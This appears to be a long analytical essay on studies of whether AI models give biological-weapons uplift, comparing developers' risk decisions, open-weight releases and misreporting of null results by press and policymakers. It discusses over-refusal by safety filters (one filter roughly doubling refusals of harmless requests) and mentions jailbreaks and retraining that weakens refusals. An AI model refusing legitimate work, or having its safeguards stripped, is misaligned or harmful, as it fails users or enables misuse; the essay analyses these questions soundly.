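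Meta had also changed its approach by 2026. In April it published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta was "unable to rule out" that a public release without safeguards would contribute to chemical or biological catastrophe, so it rated the model "high risk" before safeguards. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up monitoring for persistent misuse. Meta judged that these measures reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which its rules allow release.

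The evidence also differed from 2024's. The report's summary of results lists tests of the model alone and no trial with people. Some tests are benchmarks, and others measure whether the model can help with particular bottlenecks in an attack. Muse Spark scored 50% on the biological bottlenecks, and an open-weight model that Meta doesn't name scored 56%. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk, although it could have argued that the model added nothing to what people could already download.

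Meta concluded from a human trial in 2024 that the risk was low, but in 2026 it concluded from tests of the model that the risk might be high. High benchmark scores can't show that novices would succeed, as the null results in the laboratory illustrate. But because they make it much harder to rule success out, they can be enough to require safeguards under the ruled-out standard. By July, in its report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could not rule out the high-risk level for cybersecurity either.

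### Anthropic's judgements on known and novel weapons

The main worry behind the ASL-3 decision was help with known chemical and biological weapons, a risk Anthropic now covers with its CB-1 threshold. The company still filters biology questions heavily. In his blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited this filtering as an example of putting safety first, and Mowshowitz agrees that it came at a substantial cost.

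Anthropic has judged that its models do not reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Part of the evidence for this judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in autumn 2026, was an exercise in which experts worked on difficult research problems with the model for up to 16 hours. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within the time limit without the model. Graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

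These figures suggest a large and growing benefit, but they are opinions about what would have happened without the AI, and there was no internet-only group to check them against. The reassuring evidence was the low quality of the work. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was bad at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered.

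If experts working with a model can't produce a feasible plan, the danger is limited. Unlike an argument from a null result, this one holds even if the model helped them a great deal. It depends on the experts getting the best out of the model in 16 hours, and Anthropic reported that problems with its own software hindered them.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have meant that it did. Without a published cutoff, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company ruled out the danger or did not see enough evidence of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also updates the threshold for novel weapons.

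*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to make such judgements checkable. It sets criteria for deciding whether a model has crossed a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threshold. The criteria cover who may take part in the study, how many casualties the imagined weapon must be able to cause (at least 100), and how often users must succeed. Fixed criteria would make it harder for a company to reinterpret a result afterwards. But one criterion requires researchers to detect material uplift rather than rule it out, so a study that is too small could still lead them to conclude that a dangerous model had not crossed the threshold.

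### What false alarms cost

The main argument for the shown standard is that safeguards also affect people who mean no harm. Meta's Llama 3 report describes Llama Guard 3, a filter that checks both questions and answers. In English, it cut the rate of answers that broke Meta's safety policy by 86% but roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. Anthropic accepts that its ASL-3 classifiers may sometimes block legitimate questions.

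Even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a company receives a million biology questions a day, and ten of them are from people planning harm. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop nine or ten harmful questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Some of the people it blocks will be working on vaccines or studying for exams. If the model gives attackers no real help, the filter inconveniences these people without preventing any harm.

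The ruled-out standard also requires evidence that is expensive and, in biology, slightly dangerous to collect. OpenAI limited its GPT-4 study to 100 people partly because every repeat would expose more people to information about biological threats. Companies replace their models long before anyone could finish a trial large enough to rule out a doubling, so developers may be unable to rule out uplift for any capable model. If so, the classification would no longer distinguish models that might be dangerous from models that are.

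Supporters of the ruled-out standard reply that missing a danger is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, because the first could contribute to an epidemic while the second annoys many people a little.

Suppose safeguards cost $100 million a year in engineering and lost work, and releasing a model without them causes expected harm worth $5 billion a year if its uplift is dangerous. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the uplift is dangerous exceeds 100 million ÷ 5 billion, or 2%.

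If the analyst starts with no view about the effect, the borderline trial with a ratio of 1.4 leaves about a 13% chance that the true ratio is above 2. That is well above the break-even chance of 2%, so the company should add safeguards. After the trial with four times as many people, the chance falls to about 1%, and the company should not add them. If safeguards cost $1 billion a year, the break-even chance would be 20%. The company could release the model without them after the borderline trial, but not after the trial with a quarter of the participants, which leaves a 29% chance.

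Neither standard produces that last pair of decisions. Both standards are shortcuts for a calculation whose inputs nobody knows well, and the ruled-out standard is the better shortcut when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent. That seems likely for filters on a narrow set of weapons questions, but it is less clear for broad filters that block many ordinary biology questions.

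### Releases that nobody can reverse

The calculation above assumes that the company can reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers largely can, by tightening filters, withdrawing the model or closing particular accounts. In September 2026, for example, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These steps can prevent further harm but cannot undo harm already done.

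Nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them. The developer can't monitor how people use the copies or add a filter to them, and users can try to remove the model's safety training. A null result used to justify such a release has to hold for as long as anyone has a copy, including after users have found better ways to get help from the model. Suppose a company would notice and fix a dangerous hosted model within six months, but copies of an open one would stay useful to attackers for five years. If both did harm at the same rate, the expected harm from a mistake would be ten times as large for the open model.

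A company that hosts its model can choose among safeguards, but the only dependable safeguard for an open model is to keep its weights private. This has greater drawbacks than a filter because researchers lose the chance to inspect and adapt the model, and businesses lose control over their own data. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants the United States to remove hurdles for open models so that American ones can be the best in the world.

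Another argument is that holding back one model achieves little. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal on open-weight release, notes that open models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. If a rival will soon publish an equally capable model, a company that publishes now is responsible only for the extra harm until then. In the example, that would shorten the mistake from five years to a few months.

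Reflection used a version of this argument for its model Beam in late 2026. It compared Beam with open-weight models that people could already download, called its added contribution to biological weapons "immaterial", and rated the risk "Limited". This is a reasonable way to estimate what one release adds, but if every developer uses it, the baseline rises with each release. If five successive releases each helped novices 1.2 times as much as the one before, the total increase would be about 2.5-fold. A small trial would be unlikely to detect any one of those steps.

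*Beyond the Binary* recommends a tiered system instead, in which developers open a model in stages, depending on how safe it has been shown to be and the risks of its context. Developers would then be strictest about ruling out uplift where a mistake is hardest to reverse.

Meta's recent releases partly follow this pattern. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta has kept its newest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its first open Muse model, released in August 2026, was the much smaller Muse Glimmer.

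On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.2. It is a later version of the model that Meta had rated, in April and July, as high risk before safeguards. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because of the open release, and that the model met the thresholds Meta's rules require. The model can run on two desktop computers.

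Monitoring for persistent misuse had helped bring Muse Spark down to "moderate or lower" in April, but Meta can't monitor use on other people's computers. The open version therefore relies more on its safety training, and the release came with support for tools that let users train the model further. Those tools have many legitimate uses, but people can also use them to weaken refusals.

Meta published detailed results in a model card on the day it released Muse Spark Open and promised a full evaluation report "soon". By the time outside experts can check that report for mistakes, other people will already have downloaded the weights. The delay would matter less for a hosted model, because experts who found a mistake could still persuade the company to tighten its safeguards.

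### Safeguards before the trial

Under the shown standard, a company would wait for evidence of uplift before building safeguards. Anthropic argued for building them first. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need ASL-3 protections, but began to put them in place in anticipation of later models. Anthropic said this let it develop, test and refine the protections "before we needed them".

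The timing supports this, because a trial's results may come out after the next model. Filters also take time to develop, because people keep finding ways around them. Anthropic expected to discover new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) after release, so it offered rewards to people who found them and planned to train new filters on similar examples. If a company starts this work only after a trial shows dangerous uplift, it has to withdraw the model or leave it without adequate filters until the work is done.

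Experience since then suggests that early practice is useful and that adopting safeguards doesn't guarantee they are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. As a result, Anthropic downgraded its earlier verdict on the risk. The gap did not involve the general public, but the company would have had less chance of finding and fixing it if it had waited for proof of danger before installing the classifiers.

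Adding safeguards early has drawbacks. Engineers may protect against the wrong thing if nobody has yet measured where the model helps. A company that already has safeguards may also see less reason to pay for a trial that could show they are unnecessary. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep testing Claude Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it found that the model had not passed the threshold. Filters on a hosted model are easy to remove or adjust, which is a strong reason to begin with more protection than the evidence clearly requires.

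Precaution also depends on what a company does when its safeguards aren't good enough. In the cases above, all three companies released their models with safeguards when they couldn't rule out uplift. The strictest version of the ruled-out standard would require them to hold a model back if its safeguards failed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who says that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own in such a case.

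## How the press and policymakers have reported null results

Most people who hear about an uplift study never read it. They see a headline, a newsletter item or a sentence in a government document. An AI company deciding whether to release a model has its own data, but a legislator usually has only someone else's summary, so the wording of that summary matters.

### OpenAI's study in the news

OpenAI's 2024 study estimated that GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after the company corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy".

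Gizmodo's headline *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won't Make a Bioweapon* attributes to OpenAI a claim it never made. The company had compared written answers to research questions, and it noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Just below the headline, Gizmodo wrote that ChatGPT "only makes it a little easier to commit bioterrorism". Both the comforting headline and the alarming line below it go too far, because the study was about finding information, not carrying out an attack.

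Gizmodo's article also reports an "8.8% increase in accuracy in creating a bioweapon". The gain was 0.88 points, or 8.8% of the ten-point scale, but the percentage increase depends on the baseline score. If the experts without GPT-4 averaged 5 points, for example, the increase was about 18%. The article also says that participants used a research version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions. Only the experts used that version, so readers could not know that refusals may explain part of the students' smaller gain.

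Gizmodo then questioned whether a few percentage points is a small increase when the outcome could be the end of humanity. Small uplifts can matter if the harm is large enough, but Gizmodo treated a gain in scores as if it were an equal gain in the chance of a successful attack.

A blog post that collects quotations from other coverage is titled *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*. OpenAI had reported how much GPT-4 helped, but the title describes how likely it was to help. These can be very different. In the Active Site trial, the estimated gain on a typical laboratory task was a modest 1.4-fold, but the estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%.

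The same post quotes a report that, according to a footnote in the study, GPT-4 gave "all participants" a significant advantage in total accuracy. This overstates the finding. The footnote described what OpenAI would have found if it had tested only total accuracy, and it almost certainly referred only to the experts.

The clearest case of a null result taken as proof of safety is *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an item in the newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI. It lists all four gains in accuracy and completeness and notes that they were not significant. It concludes that GPT-4 poses "negligible additional risk" and is no more likely than web search to help someone build a biological weapon. It welcomes this as an antidote to the fears spread by "AI alarmists".

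The study does not support calling the gain "negligible". By the rough limit worked out from OpenAI's footnote, the gain for experts could be nearly 1.8 points out of ten, about twice the estimate. Nor does the study support the newsletter's claim that the model gave people no more information than they could have found on the web. It measured what people did find and write down, not what they could have found, and those with GPT-4 gave somewhat more complete answers.

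A chatbot could save people the work of finding facts, even if every fact is online. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a combined answer and searching for the pieces. But participants in OpenAI's study were no faster with GPT-4, so the study offers little evidence that his argument holds for that model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* is much more careful, apart from its title. It gives the gains in points on the ten-point scale and repeats OpenAI's explanation that the models' longer answers may account for the gain in completeness. It also warns that the study tested only access to information, with a version of GPT-4 that had no tools, and calls the results preliminary at best. It doesn't mention the correction for multiple comparisons, so readers can't tell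 that "not significant" depended on an unusually strict threshold. The article is no longer than an ordinary news story, which suggests that lack of space doesn't explain the errors elsewhere.

### RAND's conclusion

In March, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the OpenAI and RAND studies were being read as more definitive than they were. He quoted RAND's conclusion that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and said it may be an overstatement because RAND studied only the writing of plans.

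RAND's sample was also too small to detect anything but a very large gain. It had 15 teams of three people and four attack scenarios. For each scenario, one team had the first chatbot and another had the second, so only four teams had each chatbot. Two unsound steps then turned "we did not detect a difference in plans" into "there is no difference in plans", and that into "there is no difference in risk".

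Walsh also pointed out that OpenAI's study gave participants no credit for correct steps that came after an early step they had missed. Someone who got everything right except the beginning would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 mostly helped with later steps, this rule would have hidden some of the uplift.

His article was meant to stop people from overreading the studies, but his own summary of them is not entirely accurate either. He writes that both studies found that a chatbot gave users no edge in planning, although OpenAI had reported a mild uplift that was too small to be conclusive. He also writes that OpenAI's results would have been significant without the correction, but the company had said this only about total accuracy. The first simplification understates OpenAI's findings, and the second overstates them.

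### From the Commerce Department to a California bill

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Its security chapter, *Public Safety*, cites RAND's study several times, including for the statement that it "remains unclear" how much weapons-related information open models provide beyond what people can find with closed models or search engines. This is a sound reading. RAND's study compared chatbots with the internet and did not compare open models with closed ones, so it could not have settled the question.

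A few paragraphs later, the agency wrote that no current models, open or closed, "offer uplift on these tasks" relative to information on the internet. This claim is much too strong. "These tasks" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while RAND had studied two unnamed models and only biological attacks. Six months earlier, OpenAI had estimated a gain for experts.

The footnote to that sentence cites no uplift study and offers only AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterpoint. Anyone who reads the sentence without the rest of the chapter will not know that the agency called the question unclear.

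NTIA's recommendation didn't depend on the stronger claim that there was no uplift. The agency advised the government to collect evidence about open models, including how they differ from closed ones, and to compare it with specified thresholds to decide when the risks justified a change of approach. Uncertainty about uplift is a good reason to monitor, and arguably a better one than a finding of no uplift. But the plan has a weakness because, as the agency notes, nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights.

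The report soon became evidence in a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, urged State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to set the bill aside. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help create weapons. She also asked whether the risks of open models might justify the bill's precautions and answered that "current evidence suggests otherwise", citing the Commerce Department's report.

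Lofgren's letter doesn't mention an uplift study, so the link to RAND is indirect. For the lack of evidence, she cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, which is about marginal risk, the extra risk from open models compared with closed models or existing tools such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues find that past studies do not clearly assess marginal risk in most cases. They call the evidence weak for several kinds of misuse and recommend more empirical work.

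"Little scientific evidence" is a fair description of the paper, since it means that nobody had measured the risk well. The paper does not support the conclusion that "current evidence suggests otherwise," which implies that someone had measured the risk and found it low. The monitoring recommendation does support Lofgren's narrower point that the Commerce Department saw no case for restrictions yet.

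Lofgren's strongest argument doesn't depend on any null result. She wrote that a law relying on standardised tests was premature because developers did not yet have such tests to confirm that a model might cause critical harm. But if testing is too immature to show that a model is dangerous, it can't show that a model is safe either. What a legislator should do then depends on who should bear the burden of proof, the same choice that separates the "shown" and "ruled-out" standards for developers. Lofgren in effect applied the "shown" standard to legislation. That is a defensible political judgement, but the studies of 2024 were too weak to support or refute it.

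### The International AI Safety Reports

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, treats uplift studies more carefully. It describes them as studies of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, and says they are useful only if companies or regulators have first decided how much risk is tolerable. Otherwise, each new model may add only a little risk while the total rises to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

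A null result from comparing a new open model with last year's should reassure a government only if last year's model was acceptable.

Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out before the results of the Active Site trial, which cite the report. According to its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies strengthened safeguards in 2025 after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that their models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This wording is sound because it doesn't turn a failure to rule out that possibility into a finding that the models do help novices.

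A writer trying to be brief may shorten "testing could not rule out" to "testing found" and so report an uplift that nobody measured. "Pre-deployment testing" also covers very different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 included a small trial with people, while OpenAI's short statement about ChatGPT agent mentions no such trial.

### The Active Site trial in 2026

In a long article on AI and biological weapons, which Hindustan Times republished, *The Economist* reported that AI models "provided no significant uplift" in the trial and that four people with AI completed the core tasks, one fewer than in the internet-only group. Both statements are correct, but the article omits that the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and that the result is also compatible with AI doubling the success rate.

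The article doesn't name the models or say that the trial took place in the summer of 2025, but it handles the age of the result well. It notes that four models with better biological abilities came out in the six months before publication and that, according to Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, they seem less prone to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. It adds that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

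The article oversimplifies why participants failed. After quoting Torres on the models' wrong answers, it says these answers doomed the participants' efforts. But bad advice was only part of the problem, since more than half of the people in the AI group who had a workable plan for the DNA task still failed at it.

Torres also told the magazine that the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. That is a suitably modest claim, but most of the participants, though novices at laboratory work, did have some scientific background. According to Hong and colleagues, half came from biological subjects, another 32% from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and only 18% from the humanities or other fields. People with no scientific education might gain less from a chatbot because they understand less of its advice, or more because they know less to begin with,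 and the trial included too few of them to tell which.

Olvera reported more of the details, including that the models dated from mid-2025 and that fewer than 8% of participants completed the whole set of tasks. Olvera wrote that people with AI "performed better on individual virology tasks" but had "no meaningful improvement" in the complete workflow. The first claim is a little too strong. The trend was positive, but the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, and no single task showed a significant difference among everyone randomised. The second claim is also too strong, because the data don't exclude a doubling, which would be a meaningful improvement.

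Other careful readers also wrote as if the trial had shown no uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues titled their transcript analysis *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which assumes that the models did not. Their findings don't depend on this assumption, since the models' mistakes about DNA pieces would have mattered whether the overall uplift was zero or 1.4-fold. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* describes the participants as 153 undergraduates, although about one in five were not undergraduates. It usefully discusses the trial together with the computer-based study published in the same month, which found a large uplift.

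Comparing the trial's result with what people had expected is a better-supported way to report it. The median forecasts implied a gain of 15 percentage points, which the trial's interval excludes. "AI helped novices less than experts expected" is therefore a stronger and more accurate headline than "AI did not help novices". This holds only for the gain in percentage points, because the trial does not exclude the forecast ratio of 2.25.

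In his METR post about the trial's lessons for policy, Luca Righetti wrote that the result led several people to revise their risk estimates "somewhat downwards", which agrees with the forecasters' later answers. He stressed that the trial covers only one way AI could add to the risk, and advised policymakers to consider all the available evidence. But he also wrote that the trial suggests "current" risk is lower than most experts had thought. The data were already six months old in February 2026, so this claim needed the qualification he gave elsewhere in the post, that the result is a mid-2025 snapshot.

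### Reports that erred towards alarm

Positive results can be overstated too. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI made novices almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gives that figure correctly in the text, but its title is about doing laboratory work. The article adds that the institute tested the capability in a real laboratory. Even if a written protocol works in a laboratory, that doesn't show that the novice who wrote it could carry it out.

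The article has some other support for its title, as it also quotes the institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. But success with AI is uplift only if people without AI do worse. In the Active Site trial, 69% of the AI group grew human cells, which would look impressive on its own, but 55% of the internet-only group also grew them.

*The Economist* made a similar omission when it reported the computer-based study. It compared the Virology Capabilities Test scores of novices who used AI with those of leading experts, but didn't give the score of novices without AI. The comparison with experts doesn't measure uplift. The title is *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, so a reader who saw only the title would expect the opposite of the trial result the article reports.

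### Which errors recur

The table compares how seven accounts described the study they reported. None of them gave an interval for the result.

| Account | Study | Were the models named or dated? | Was planning kept apart from building? | Were the users described? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | OpenAI | Yes | Only in a caveat near the end | Yes |
| *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* | OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
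| The Decoder | OpenAI | Yes | Yes, except in the title | Yes |
| Walsh | OpenAI and RAND | GPT-4 only | Yes | Partly |
| NTIA | RAND, cited nearby | No | Not in the sentence on uplift | No |
| Hindustan Times | Active Site | No | Yes | Yes |
| Olvera | Active Site | Dated to mid-2025 | Yes | Yes |

The missing interval is the most damaging omission, because without it a reader can't distinguish a study that found little uplift from one that was unlikely to detect any. The researchers share the blame. The abstract of the Active Site paper gives success rates and a p-value for the primary endpoint but leaves out the interval and the low power, which appear only in the body. The only interval in the abstract, 0.74 to 2.62, belongs to the later pooled analysis. The abstract also concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures, but the data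 don't rule out a doubling.

Active Site's own post gives a best estimate of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4, but confusingly places it directly after the success rates of 5% and 7%. A reader would naturally take this range as the uncertainty in those two percentages, but it comes from the statistical model that pools all five tasks. The interval for the two percentages is much wider, from 0.24 to 2.62.

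Journalists had less excuse for leaving out the age of the models in this trial, since the paper includes "mid-2025" in its title and conclusions. RAND, by contrast, didn't name its two chatbots, and Walsh pointed out that this prevents anyone from comparing the result with those of other studies or working out which kinds of model it applies to. When a study doesn't name its models, a government agency can easily write about "current models" in general.

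Planning a bioweapon is confused with building one partly because of vocabulary. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, describes a chain that runs from a person's intention through an idea, biological data and a live organism to testing and release. OpenAI and RAND studied the written part of that chain. But OpenAI's phrase "biological threat creation accuracy" sounds like a measure of how well people create threats, so Gizmodo's "accuracy in creating a bioweapon" barely distorts it.

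The Active Site trial had a milder version of the same problem. The organisation's post refers to success "end-to-end" and to the tasks needed to synthesise a virus "from scratch", and METR and Olvera also used "end-to-end". Yet Hong and colleagues list among their limitations that participants did not combine the steps into an end-to-end workflow. For the virus task, participants received the DNA they needed, so they didn't have to use what they had assembled themselves. "All three core tasks" would have been more accurate. The looser wording could lead readers to think that the null result covers the whole process, or that the nine successful participants built a virus from nothing.

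The fourth recurring error is applying a result for one group of users to everyone. RAND's conclusion about "a non-state actor" covers everyone from a lone amateur to a group with trained scientists, but a team with more relevant experience, which RAND added late, scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. *The Economist* also repeated an overstatement by the Active Site researchers, that heavier users of the models "did not perform better", although the estimate was positive and very uncertain.

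Researchers can make some of these errors less likely by wording their summaries carefully. The summary of *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* states that the study "was not sufficiently powered to yield statistically significant results", which would be hard to report as "AI provides no uplift". But this wording can suggest that a larger study would have found a significant effect, which nobody knows. Giving the estimate and its uncertainty interval in the same sentence avoids both problems.
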